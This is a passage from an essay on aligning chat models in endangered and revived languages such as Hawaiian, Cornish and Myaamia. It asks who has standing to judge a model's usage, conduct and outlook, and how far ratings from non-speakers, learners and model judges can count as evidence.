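A better objection is that users of the language can't see the model's standard or contest it. The Cornish specification names the eight committee members who negotiated it in three meetings in 2007 and 2008, lists the spellings they allowed, and explains why. A review board considered users' complaints in 2013, and the Akademi now promises to keep further changes to a minimum. A Late Cornish speaker who thinks the standard is unfair knows what it contains and whom to write to. A chat model comes with no such list, and its preferred spelling could change with the next version without anyone announcing or noticing it.

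Late Cornish became less visible under the official standard, which shows that an open process doesn't guarantee equal treatment. But such a process does let people point to the promise of equal status and complain that it has been broken.

A developer could make a model's standard much easier to contest with little effort. The model could use the Standard Written Form by default, tell users which variety it is writing, switch when they ask, and mark new words as proposals, as the Akademi does. The developer would still need Cornish speakers to check that the model did this, and some of the people most able to check have refused to work with generative AI.

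## Who has standing to speak for a language

If a developer asks several people to check a model's Hawaiian, they may well disagree. An elder might reject *anilā*, a recently coined word for "weather", because nobody in her family ever used it, while a teacher might defend it because all his pupils understand it. To choose between their answers, the developer needs to decide who has standing, meaning which people or bodies are entitled to have their judgement about the language count.

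Standing means being entitled to a say in decisions about a language. It differs from competence, the ability to understand and judge text in the language, and from legal ownership. A retired professor in Germany might read Hawaiian better than most Hawaiians do and still have no say in whether Hawaiians should coin a word for weather. A woman whose grandparents were slapped by teachers for speaking Hawaiian may have a say in that, even if she can't read the sentence the model wrote. A publisher can hold the copyright in a Hawaiian dictionary without being entitled to decide what counts as Hawaiian.

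Standing is also different from political representation, since an elder can be entitled to her opinion without speaking for anyone else. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others keep treating as spokespersons even though they and their group both reject the role. A developer would treat an elder as a spokesperson if it collected her ratings and then announced that the Hawaiian community had approved its model.

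The Hawaiian word *kuleana* covers much of what standing means and adds a duty. The Hawaiian scholar Sam Noʻeau Warner, quoted in *Beyond endangerment in Indigenous language reclamation* (McCarty, 2017), explained it as the "right, responsibility, and authority" of Indigenous peoples to speak and decide for themselves.

### Elders and school-taught speakers of Hawaiian

In 1896, three years after American businessmen overthrew the Hawaiian Kingdom, a law made English the language of every school. By the 1950s, families had stopped raising children in Hawaiian everywhere except Niʻihau, a small, privately owned island. *He ʻŌlelo na nā Mākuahine ʻElua* (Gilbert, 2026) cites estimates of about 2,000 elderly native speakers outside the Niʻihau community in 1972 and a couple of dozen in 2019. Activists began rebuilding the language through schools in the 1980s, and most speakers today learned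 it from other new speakers. In 2001–02, only one of the 121 teachers in Hawaiian-medium schools outside the Niʻihau community was a native speaker.

Keao NeSmith learned Hawaiian as a young man by living with his grandmother, who used to say that "university Hawaiian" was different from hers. In *Tutu's Hawaiian and the Emergence of a Neo-Hawaiian Language* (2002), he calls the school variety neo-Hawaiian and lists 17 ways in which it differs from what native speakers say. For instance, its speakers have an English accent and nearly always use one pattern for the past where native speakers have eight.

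Some of the differences involve more than grammar. New speakers made the word *kiuke* from the English "cute", but NeSmith's grandmother taught him that it is more fitting to call a baby *pupuka*, "ugly", because praise might make a jealous person or spirit wish the child harm. A chat model congratulating new parents in Hawaiian would probably tell them their baby is beautiful. Many new speakers would rate that answer highly, but an elder might object to both its usage and its moral outlook, finding it rude or even dangerous.

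In *Language and Identity Choice in Catalonia* (2005), the anthropologist Kathryn Woolard distinguishes two beliefs that give a language authority. One is authenticity, the belief that a way of speaking has value because it comes from particular people in a particular place. A Corsican speaker who disliked a proposed standard, for example, complained that it was "a nowhere Corsican". The other is anonymity, the belief that a language such as English or French suits everyone because it belongs to nobody in particular. Woolard stresses that these are beliefs, and that a supposedly neutral standard belongs to some people more than others.

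School Hawaiian has some of the authority of a standard, but many learners want to sound like their grandparents. One learner whom Gilbert quotes found the Hawaiian on television clear and correct but not the kind they wanted to speak. A chat model's Hawaiian would probably blend the usage of many writers and so be even more of a "nowhere" Hawaiian, tied to no particular place.

The case for deferring to native speakers is that their speech is what learners set out to learn. If a textbook and an elder disagree about what Hawaiian speakers say, the textbook needs correcting, since it only describes how people like her speak. Gilbert retells how Malaki Kanahele Jr., a father from the Niʻihau community, held up the standard Hawaiian dictionary at a gathering and said that his family had never needed it. He said his grandfather and father had been the dictionary, "and now I am the dictionary."

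Native speakers differ among themselves, and some have lost confidence. Leimamo Lee, a native speaker from Maui, said on the radio in 1986 that many like her could understand Hawaiian but were afraid to speak it because they thought they had become incompetent. Deferring to native speakers today mostly means deferring to Niʻihau, where people often say *t* where other Hawaiians say *k*. A learner whose grandmother came from Molokaʻi may not want that. Native speakers' habits also can't settle what to call something they never discussed, so Hawaiians once asked the speakers themselves. According to a 2014 Cascade PBS interview with the language activist Larry Kimura, the committee that coined new words in the late 1980s consisted mainly of seven native speakers from four island counties. Gilbert reports that new speakers now make up most of it.

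NeSmith's colleagues defended new speakers by saying that all languages change, that old texts and recordings make school Hawaiian as genuine as any other, and that the native speakers' time has passed. NeSmith replies that native speakers are the ones who change a language, so learners who mostly talk to each other are creating a new one. This rule seems too strict. Norse settlers who learned English as adults probably helped to change it, and under the rule nobody could have changed Wampanoag between the death of its last native speaker and the birth of Mae Baird. His other replies are better. Learners can't ask the speaker on an old recording what they meant, and some native speakers of Hawaiian are still alive.

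Gilbert, a new speaker who began learning far from Hawaiʻi, bases his own defence on Hawaiian ideas of kinship. In older Hawaiian society, a child could have two acknowledged fathers and claim rank through both. Gilbert proposes that new speakers' Hawaiian similarly has two mothers, traditional Hawaiian and the language they grew up with, usually English. He also urges new speakers to seek out native ones. The kinship argument gives new speakers a good reason not to feel like impostors. It doesn't help decide whether *anilā* is a good word, because belonging to the language's family doesn't mean they should win an argument with an elder.

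The more serious complaint against new speakers is about power. In 1996 NeSmith attended a conference for teachers in Hawaiian-medium schools. Five of the forty or more people there were native speakers from the Niʻihau community, and none gave a keynote. His discussion group was trying to work out how a native Hawaiian views art. A Niʻihau teacher said that art was an aspect of the person, a deftness that could show in the most ordinary act, and not the thing produced. A new speaker then raised something unrelated, and the group discussed that instead, though presumably everyone in the room would have said that the Niʻihau teacher had standing.

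Part of the dispute might disappear if people treated the two varieties as separate languages. *Research Study of Olelo Niihau* (Wong, NeSmith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Niʻihau community already does. It lists words and grammar found only in Niʻihau speech, which is so fast that new speakers often can't follow it. A 1980 state schoolbook printed its text in English, Hawaiian and Niʻihau. On this view, Niʻihau families would have final authority over their own language without overruling teachers in Honolulu. A developer could respect this with little effort by labelling Niʻihau text separately, but it would still have to decide which variety to teach a learner who didn't specify.

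### Descendants, institutions and outsiders

Most Hawaiians don't speak Hawaiian. NeSmith's mother and her ten siblings grew up with parents who spoke it only to other adults, because their parents' generation had learned at school that Hawaiian would hold children back. If only speakers had standing, the schools that suppressed the language would also have denied these descendants a say in its future.

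*Producing language reclamation by decolonising 'language'* (Leonard, 2017) gives another reason to include them. It distinguishes revitalization, which people usually measure by the number of speakers, from reclamation, in which a community claims its right to a language and sets its own goals. One community might want fluent children, and another might care most about prayers or place names. A developer that judges its model by how many people the model teaches has already chosen the goal for the community.

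Descendants who don't speak the language can't tell whether a sentence is right. They may also outnumber speakers by a hundred to one and vote for goals that only the speakers can carry out. Their claim to speak for the language is therefore weak on usage norms, but strong on what a model should be for and what outlook it should express.

A developer would usually find it easiest to deal with an official body, such as a tribal government or Akademi Kernewek in Cornwall. Such a body can consult people, publish a decision and hear complaints about it. Citizens can also vote a tribal government out. But a government represents its citizens, whether or not they use the language, and tribes with separate governments may share a language, as the Mashpee and Aquinnah Wampanoag do.

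A language organisation can also override the people who speak the language best. In the early 1990s, Niʻihau families on the island of Kauaʻi set up their own school, and ʻAha Pūnana Leo, the organisation behind Hawaiian-medium education, helped with books and salaries. The organisation wanted teaching in Hawaiian only, with an hour of English a day from the fifth grade. The parents wanted more English, since their children already spoke Hawaiian at home. In May 1999, board members told them that the community couldn't run a school by itself and asked everyone to sign one of two sheets, either supporting the organisation or agreeing to leave. This is NeSmith's account, based on interviews with the Niʻihau side and his own attendance at the meeting, and the board might tell it differently. Even so, the policy was designed to create new speakers, and it suited these families poorly because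 they had never stopped speaking Hawaiian.

Outside linguists can claim standing because of their expertise. A specialist in Algonquian languages may be the only person who can say that no Myaamia noun has a certain ending, and has no relatives or teachers in the community to offend by saying so. Amery (2013) points out in *Authenticity and the correction of errors in the context of language reclamation* that linguists leave correctness to native speakers in most languages. In a revived language, however, the linguist can end up as the judge. Leonard describes critics' complaint that researchers have decided who counts as a "good" speaker and treated goals for large languages as the norm. A linguist's evidence about an ending should count, but it doesn't give the linguist a say in whether the Miami should want a new word.

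Enthusiasts with no family tie to the language have the weakest claim, though they sometimes do much of the work. Woolard's *Singular and plural* finds that people in Catalonia increasingly treat authenticity as a project rather than a matter of origins, which would let a committed outsider earn a place. But Catalan has millions of speakers and a regional government behind it, so newcomers are unlikely to drown out the people who grew up with it. Outsiders did drown out native speakers on Greenlandic Wikipedia.

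Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the voices of Native women until Native writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others, because refusing to do so can mean abandoning those who need support, but she asks speakers to be accountable for what they say and to look at its effects. By that test, Kenneth Wehr, who isn't from Greenland, did well to delete nonsense from the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but his competence alone would not have entitled him to decide whether Greenlanders should have one.

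### Whether past speakers have a say

People who revive a language often feel that they owe something to its dead speakers. Some philosophers think this feeling makes sense only as a way of talking about the living. *The interests of the dead* quotes Ernest Partridge's argument that an interest must belong to somebody, and that after death there is nobody for it to belong to. On this view, it is absurd to say that we owe something to a dead person P, because "there is no P" to owe it to.

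Joel Feinberg argued that some interests survive death, much as a person's debts do. If someone spreads lies about you and you never find out, they still seem to have harmed you, because you had an interest in your reputation itself, not just in feeling respected. Feinberg saw no reason why harm should require you to be alive if it doesn't require you to know about it.

George Pitcher argued that when someone is harmed after her death, the victim is the living person she was before she died. This doesn't require later events to change the past. If the world ended under the president after Ronald Reagan, Pitcher wrote, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Similarly, if someone betrays a woman's trust after her death, it was already true during her life that her trust would be betrayed.

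Critics can still deny that this made her life worse. *Posthumous Harm* notes that some of them rely on hedonism, the view that only experiences such as pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. A hedonist has to say that lies you never discover don't harm you either, which many people find hard to believe.

Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, past speakers have only a limited say. Kimura recorded many elders for a Hawaiian radio programme that began in the early 1970s. An elder who told her family's stories on it probably had an interest in not being credited with invented ones, so a model that attributed invented stories to her would wrong her. She is much less likely to have had an interest in which word for "sink" people would use fifty years later.

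Many past speakers also wanted their children to speak English. NeSmith's grandmother was one of them, and taking such wishes at face value would weigh against reviving Hawaiian. She later spoke Hawaiian with her grandson, so she would plausibly have chosen differently without the pressure from schools. But that argument requires living people to decide what the dead would have wanted.

Neither Sumerian nor Latin has a heritage community to make that decision, although the Catholic Church can reasonably claim authority over the Latin of its own documents. If a model invented a letter by Cicero and presented it as real, Pitcher could say that this wronged Cicero, while Partridge could say that it wronged only the readers who were misled. A developer has good reason to prevent this on either view.

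### Recovering past values from old text

If past speakers should have some say, one might try to reconstruct their views with a model trained only on text from their time or earlier. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed such models for behavioural science in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, hoping to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the texts.

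Researchers have built several language models from historical texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. Its developers scanned old pages with conventional software because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into the text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese. As with Latin, people kept writing Classical Chinese long after they stopped speaking it.

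Asking a current chat model to imitate a Roman would be far easier. But *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) found that the output of a modern model tuned on period text fooled an automated judge but not human readers. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares such imitations to costume drama, which presents modern assumptions in an old style.

Training only on old text removes modern assumptions, but it doesn't correct for who was able to write. *TimeCapsule*'s model learned from literature, parliamentary records and periodicals of 1800 to 1875, so it probably contains much from politicians and journalists and very little from servants. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour and that a model of texts may not represent the minds of the people who wrote them. Varnum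 accepts that bias is a problem. He told Scientific American that researchers could give some of a model's answers more weight, or compare them with other historical evidence, but that this would be a real challenge.

For Sumerian, the challenge looks nearly hopeless. The surviving text probably amounts to a few million words, tens of thousands of times less than Talkie's training data. It was written by scribes, and few other people could write. Students in scribal schools made many of the surviving copies of Sumerian literature, when nobody learned the language at home any more. A model of "Sumerian values" would therefore partly reflect what teachers gave new speakers to copy. Researchers could do little to correct this bias, since most of the other written evidence also comes from scribes.

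Hawaiian is a much better candidate because native speakers filled newspapers with it throughout the later 19th century, and the last Hawaiian-language paper closed only in 1948. A model trained on those papers might well learn that a baby should be called ugly. But the papers would contain little trace of how people on Niʻihau talked, because the alphabet that missionaries settled on in 1826 had no *t* or *r*. Wong and colleagues describe how speakers on every other island gradually changed their pronunciation to match the alphabet.

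Even a model that accurately reflected Hawaiian opinion in 1890 would only be evidence of what people thought then, and could not substitute for their consent. Living Hawaiians could consult it as they would an old newspaper, and they could disagree with it.

### Whether a model can itself be a speaker

In The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024), the linguist Ross Perlin argues that a language model is not a speaker, because words mean nothing without agency and intention, and models have neither. He describes models as finders and mimics that remix what people have written. By this argument, a model that writes good Hawaiian would not count as a new speaker, even though it learned the language late and from other people's text, as many students do.

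The claim about mimicry was debatable in 2024 and is harder to defend now that models can solve previously unsolved problems. It is harder to say whether models have intentions. According to Lewis, speakers of a language try to be truthful in it and trust each other to do the same. A well-trained model arguably tries to be truthful, but it is less clear that it trusts anyone, or that it would notice if a community changed its conventions after its training ended.

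But whatever the answers to these questions, competence would not give a model standing to speak for a language. If the German professor's excellent Hawaiian doesn't entitle him to decide what Hawaiians should want, a model's doesn't either. Gilbert's defence of new speakers depends on their relationships with teachers, elders and ancestors, and on the *kuleana* that comes with them. A learner can visit a Niʻihau family, accept correction and raise a child in the language, while a model has no relatives to answer to and loses nothing if the language disappears.

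Perlin worries most about what a community loses when people treat a model as a speaker. He works with speakers of Seke, a language of northern Nepal with about 700 speakers from five villages. Its dialects may differ as much as British and American English do, and it has no dictionary or agreed spelling, so a model's output could come to define what counts as knowing Seke. He writes that developers already use automated checks instead of native speakers, whom they consider too hard to find. If a model counts as a speaker, they have less reason to look for one. A government might also find it easier to cut funding for classes if it believes the language is preserved on a server.

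Many language activists nevertheless want models as conversation partners, which could help somebody in Gilbert's position, with almost nobody nearby to talk to. A learner can practise with a model without anyone calling it a speaker, just as people practise with recordings. But it would be hard to keep treating the model as a practice aid rather than a speaker if it were fluent, confident and always available. Maluʻihi Lee, a native speaker from the Kona district, said in 2010 that university students heard her but did not understand what she meant, and that she didn't blame them, because they were used to the school's way of speaking. Students who had also practised for years with a model trained on school Hawaiian would probably find her even harder to understand.

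## Whether feedback from non-speakers can count as alignment

A developer who can't find an elder willing to rate a model's Myaamia can still collect ratings from other sources. Contractors can compare machine translations of the model's answers, students can work through the originals with a dictionary, and another model can score thousands of answers overnight. These ratings would look the same as an elder's in a dataset, and a reward model would learn from them as easily.

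A sceptic could argue that this isn't alignment at all:

1. Aligning a model in a language means fitting it to the values of the people with standing in that language.
2. A rating is evidence of those values only if the rater understands the answer.
3. People who don't speak the language don't understand the answer.
4. So tuning a model on their ratings does not align it in that language.

The argument is mostly right about usage norms, less convincing about a model's moral outlook, and wrong about many conduct rules.

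### Whose values a model should fit

If alignment means fitting a model to certain people's values, we still have to decide what counts as their values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes six things a model could follow. It could follow a user's literal instructions, though these can lead to results she doesn't want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, or the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. It could serve her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her. Or it could follow values, doing what it morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it.

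Ratings are closest to the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to treat these as authoritative. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, or want to control how others live. They also adapt to deprivation and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Hawaiian parents who had learned at school not to pass on the language are an example. If a developer could have asked them to compare two answers about raising a child, many would have chosen the one recommending English. They had competence and standing, but their ratings would have reflected the effects of their schooling. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target.

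Gabriel supports part of the sceptic's first premise. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, because otherwise some people will impose their values on the rest. One way to look for them is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone who might turn out to be one of a language's last five speakers probably wouldn't let a large pool of outside raters decide how the language should sound.

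But Gabriel doesn't think a community's values are enough by themselves. A practice can be oppressive even if most people in a society support it. Decent communities with different values also conflict, and a technology that works worldwide is hard to divide into local versions. He suggests human rights as one possible common standard, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer reasons to accept them. On this view, a model should refuse a request in Cornish for help poisoning somebody, even if no Cornish speaker has approved the rule.

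*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The objection seems fair, since a rater told to pick the answer that better fits Hawaiian values would hardly know where to start. Asking separately about usage, conduct and outlook makes the task more manageable and shows where standing matters. Anyone can rule out help with a poisoning, whatever their standing in Hawaiian, but Hawaiians should decide whether to coin a word for weather.

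It also matters whom an answer affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences or other people's too. Whether a cook borrows the English word for baking soda is mostly her own business, but if a model recommends that word to every learner of Myaamia, other Miami people have a claim to be heard.

Sumerian is a difficult case for the sceptic because it has no heritage community that could define what alignment in it means. A model could still write Sumerian well or badly, and could agree or refuse to help with a crime when asked in Sumerian. The first premise, that alignment is defined by people with standing in the language, is therefore too strong as a general definition. A more plausible version is that a model should follow those people on the questions that are theirs to decide, within limits that apply in every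 language.

### Four raters and what each can judge

A rater may have competence in the language, standing, both or neither, so a developer might meet four kinds of rater. The table shows what each kind could contribute, assuming that raters without competence have a good translation.

| Rater | Usage norms | Conduct rules | Moral outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent elder | Can judge a sentence and has a say in the standard | Can apply general rules and point out local ones | Can judge an answer and has a say in what it should express |
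| Fluent outside linguist | Can judge a sentence against records and speakers' usage | Can apply general rules, and local ones the linguist has learned | Can describe the outlook, but has no say in whether it is right |
| Descendant who doesn't speak the language | Cannot judge a sentence, but has a say in goals such as whether to borrow words | Can apply general rules and may know local ones | Can judge the translated content and has a say in it |
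| Contractor with neither | Cannot judge a sentence | Can apply general rules | Can only apply a standard that somebody else has set |

Descendants who don't speak the language are a difficult case for a sceptic who doubts that feedback from non-speakers can count as alignment. Suppose a descendant reads an English translation of a reply in which the model tells a child that learning the language is a waste of time. She understands the reply well enough to object, and her objection is direct evidence of the values of someone with standing.

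Contractors who do not speak the language have to judge answers in translation, which usually hides errors of form, such as a wrong ending on the Myaamia noun for baking soda. Translation can also reverse their judgement of which answer better reflects the speakers' outlook. NeSmith's grandmother taught him to call a baby *pupuka*, "ugly", to avoid attracting harm. A contractor comparing translations of two answers, one calling a newborn beautiful and the other calling it ugly, would almost certainly mark down the one his grandmother thought more fitting. A note explaining the custom would fix this, but someone has to know that the note is needed.

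Translation may not save the speakers any work. If an elder has to translate all the answers for a contractor to rate, she could have rated them herself in less time. If a machine translates them, the developer needs a system that translates the language reliably, which may not exist.

For moral outlook, a developer could avoid some of this by asking descendants to compare answers written in English. They could say whether a model should encourage people to coin words, or how it should discuss the boarding schools. The developer could then rely on cross-lingual transfer, which otherwise brings in an English outlook, to carry their choices into the heritage language. Nobody appears to have tested this for a very small language, and the poor results of reward models in Bodo are a reason to check the answers afterwards. The developer would also need to limit the effect to the relevant conversations,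 since one community's choices shouldn't change the answers everyone else gets in English.

### How much a rater has to understand

A rater who understands only a little can provide some evidence, so the sceptic's second premise is wrong to treat understanding as all or nothing. Suppose a learner has a one in five chance of recognising the better of two answers and otherwise guesses. She will pick the better answer 60 percent of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. One such rating is very weak evidence, but if 101 learners like her rated the same pair independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

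Majority voting works only if the raters' mistakes are unrelated. If all 101 read the same translation and take *pupuka* as an insult, their agreement will make the mistake look well established. When each rater has a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time. So the developer has to worry more about whether non-speakers misunderstand in the same way than about how little they understand.

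There is good evidence that learners can do some kinds of labelling. In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) asked 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian to judge whether a text was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, which words were names, and where a passage answered a question. The learners averaged 7.48 correct answers out of 10, compared with 8.53 for native speakers, and took about two-thirds longer.

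Combining learners' answers closed most of the gap with native speakers. When three learners voted on each of 120 questions, the majority answer was wrong on an average of 21.5, against 19 for native speakers. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, while beginners tended to fail on complex questions. Learners with a dictionary scored higher than those with a machine translation (7.72 against 7.31), even though Google Translate handles all three languages far better than it would handle Myaamia. This may be partly because learners with a dictionary have to work through the original sentence.

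The results suggest that a Cornish project need not depend entirely on the 500 or so advanced speakers. Students from evening classes could probably catch misspellings and answers that ignore the question. The work might also help the students, since Yoo and colleagues found that learners' vocabulary and grammar improved as they worked. But those learners were reading text from existing datasets in well-documented languages. Students who spent weeks reading a model's faulty Cornish might learn its errors.

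All four tasks also had an answer key, so the study provides little evidence about moral outlook. Nor does it show that people with no knowledge of a language can do the work. Yoo and colleagues reviewed earlier projects that used complete non-speakers and found that they mostly involved easy tasks, such as picking out names. A person who doesn't understand an Indonesian sentence can often spot a name in it, but can't tell whether the sentence is condescending.

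### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use a model as the rater, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. It has no standing, and its competence in a small language is uncertain. The Bashkir study, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, reports both human and model scores for the same texts. Six language models wrote 126 texts in Bashkir. Three other models scored all of them from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language, and three native speakers scored a random sample of 100.

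| Model that wrote the texts | Grammar: model judges | Grammar: speakers | Language: model judges | Language: speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

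The judges' averages across all three criteria ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. The speakers rated GPT-2 medium's grammar close to the worst possible, but the judges gave it a middling 2.13. A developer who saw only the judges' scores would have little idea that one model wrote passable Bashkir and another wrote it very badly.

The judges partly agreed with the speakers. For grammar, both groups put the three larger models above the three small ones. Across individual texts, the correlation between the judges' scores and the speakers' was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. For correctness of language it was only 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The judges ranked GPT-2 base first on this criterion, while the speakers ranked it second from last.

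The judges also compared texts in pairs. Mistral 7B won 53 percent of its comparisons and YandexGPT 44 percent, although the speakers scored YandexGPT higher on every criterion. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured longer texts, but didn't test this. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to give higher scores to the model that speakers rated lower.

All three judges were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained mostly on Russian and English. A leading model would probably do better, but the developer would still need Bashkir speakers to find out. The speakers didn't fully agree among themselves, though they agreed enough for the usual purposes of such research.

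*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research in which language models used as judges often agreed only moderately or weakly with people. In one study of legal summaries, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete matters, such as which articles of law a summary covered, but only 0.07 on clarity and coherence. This suggests that model judges do better on criteria that someone could write down as a check than on the kind of judgement for which a developer would most want an elder.

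A model could also be a poor judge because it knows too little about the language's grammar. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* uses multiple-choice questions based on 192 entries in a linguistic atlas, such as whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o, the best of the three models tested, was right 36.7 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 23.4 percent, and always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages 53.9 percent. In a subset of 100 well-described languages, GPT-4o answered about 70 percent of questions correctly for English but 25 percent for Maricopa, an Indigenous language of Arizona.

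All three models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. The test also measures knowledge about a language rather than the ability to use it. Many fluent elders couldn't say whether their language has a "moderately small" number of consonants, but they would notice a wrong verb at once because they have used the language all their lives. But a model that has seen little Maricopa text and knows little about Maricopa grammar has no obvious basis for judging a Maricopa sentence.

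### What teachers in Hawaiʻi noticed

Even a perfect translation would not give a rater everything she needs. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu to design tools for checking AI output. They showed the teachers material from ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly English text and pictures, so language was rarely a barrier.

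What the teachers noticed depended on what they already knew. One picture incorrectly depicted an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of it, so they could not see the mistake. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop said that many new arrivals from the mainland would use the picture "without thinking twice". Most participants found a maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive, given the role of plantations in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, but some saw no bias in it.

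This partly weakens the sceptic's third premise, because people who don't speak Hawaiian can understand much of what a model says about Hawaiʻi. But it also strengthens the premise, because a rater can understand the words without knowing enough to judge the answer, and may not realise it. A contractor who can't read a Hawaiian sentence knows she can't, but if she reads a smooth English translation, she may feel confident about an answer that any Hawaiian teacher would reject.

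Teachers in one workshop also wanted to know who had taught the author of a source. Proverbs and traditional stories vary with the person telling them, so there is often no single correct version. One teacher said that "you're always going back to who was their teacher". Ordinary preference data doesn't include this information, and a contractor rating the text would have no such line of teachers to name.

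Zhao and colleagues recommend giving raters different levels of trust. Newcomers would flag possible problems for more experienced community members to review. Raters would record their reasons and could see how others had judged similar cases. People with little knowledge could then help without their opinions counting as much as an expert's. The teachers disagreed about who should run such a system. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The teachers were volunteers from two schools, so other Hawaiians might disagree in other ways.

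Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, told Scoop (2024) that, judging by the tools from OpenAI and Google, "it's clear there are no proficient Māori language speakers involved". He argued that the companies otherwise wouldn't release tools with such bad pronunciation.

Jones was talking about speech, and he inferred the absence of speakers from the poor quality of the results. The results might also be poor because a company employs Māori speakers but overrules them, or has too few recordings to do better. But he is surely right that somebody who doesn't know te reo can't hear whether a synthetic voice has mispronounced a place name. He wants companies to measure their tools against Māori standards instead of a global benchmark set by people with no expertise in the language. Once Māori experts have set such a standard and transcribed a set of recordings, an engineer who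 knows no te reo could count how many words a program gets wrong, because the transcripts would already contain all the judgements about the language.

### Acting for people who cannot be asked

When nobody with competence and standing is available, the rater has to decide on other people's behalf. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients. They can try to choose what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgement) or do what is best for her, whatever she might have said (the best-interests standard). Another model is trusteeship, in which an adult who manages money for a child must use it for the child's benefit, account for each decision and eventually hand over control.

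These approaches can lead to different ratings. Suppose a woman whose heritage language is dormant asks a model to write a prayer in it for her father's funeral. Old records show that only certain families were allowed to say such prayers, and hers wasn't one of them. In one answer the model writes the prayer, and in another it explains the restriction and declines.

A rater using substituted judgement would ask what the past speakers would have wanted, and would prefer the refusal. A rater guided by best interests might choose the prayer, since it would comfort a grieving family and the old restriction may no longer protect anyone. A trustee would be reluctant to choose either. She would prefer an answer in which the model told the woman about the restriction and helped her contact the community's language committee, and she would ask the committee for a rule to use next time. A contractor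 who had never seen the records would probably choose the prayer without knowing it was restricted.

Substituted judgement respects the speakers' own values, but the evidence for those values is often a few texts that outsiders wrote down. Raters who use it also tend to assume that a community's views have not changed since the last records. The best-interests standard avoids this assumption but lets raters apply their own idea of a good life instead. The officials who sent Native American children to English-only boarding schools also said they were acting for the children's good.

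Trusteeship seems the best fit for a developer, because most dormant languages have a heritage community that can eventually take the decision back. But a developer can easily call itself a trustee without acting as one. The United States government has long described itself as a trustee for Native Americans, and in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement over its mismanagement of money and land it held for them. A developer would deserve to be called a trustee only if the community had agreed to the arrangement, could see how the developer was using its authority, and could end the arrangement.

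### When non-speakers' ratings count

For conduct rules, a contractor's ratings can count as alignment if the rule applies in every language and the translation is accurate enough to show whether the answer breaks it. Instructions for making a poison, for example, are dangerous in any language, and a contractor can recognise them in translation. A translator may drop the dangerous detail, so someone competent should check a sample of the translations, including some that looked harmless. Local rules, such as who may say a funeral prayer, have to come from the community, and the contractor needs them in writing, with an instruction to pass doubtful cases on.

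On moral outlook, descendants' ratings can count in their own right, as long as the descendants understand the content and the developer doesn't present a few people's choices as the whole community's. A contractor's own opinion isn't evidence of the community's values, but her ratings can still help if she applies a standard the community has adopted and people with standing review enough of her decisions to catch shared misunderstandings like the one about *pupuka*.

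The sceptic is nearly right about usage norms. Non-speakers can check only what competent people have already turned into a list or a test. Someone who knows no Cornish could confirm that every word in an answer appears in the Akademi's dictionary, but not that the words make a natural sentence. Learners can check more, and a developer should test them on cases with known answers to find out how much they can judge reliably.

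The same conditions apply to a model judge. A developer should compare its ratings with speakers' ratings of the same texts, separately for each criterion, and repeat the comparison when either the judge or the chat model changes. The Bashkir comparison used 100 texts, which one speaker could rate in an hour and a half to twelve hours at the speeds in the rating studies described earlier.

If nobody can make even that check, the developer can still tune the model to refuse dangerous requests and to admit when it is unsure of a word. But the developer shouldn't describe the model as aligned with how the community uses its language, because there would be no evidence of this.

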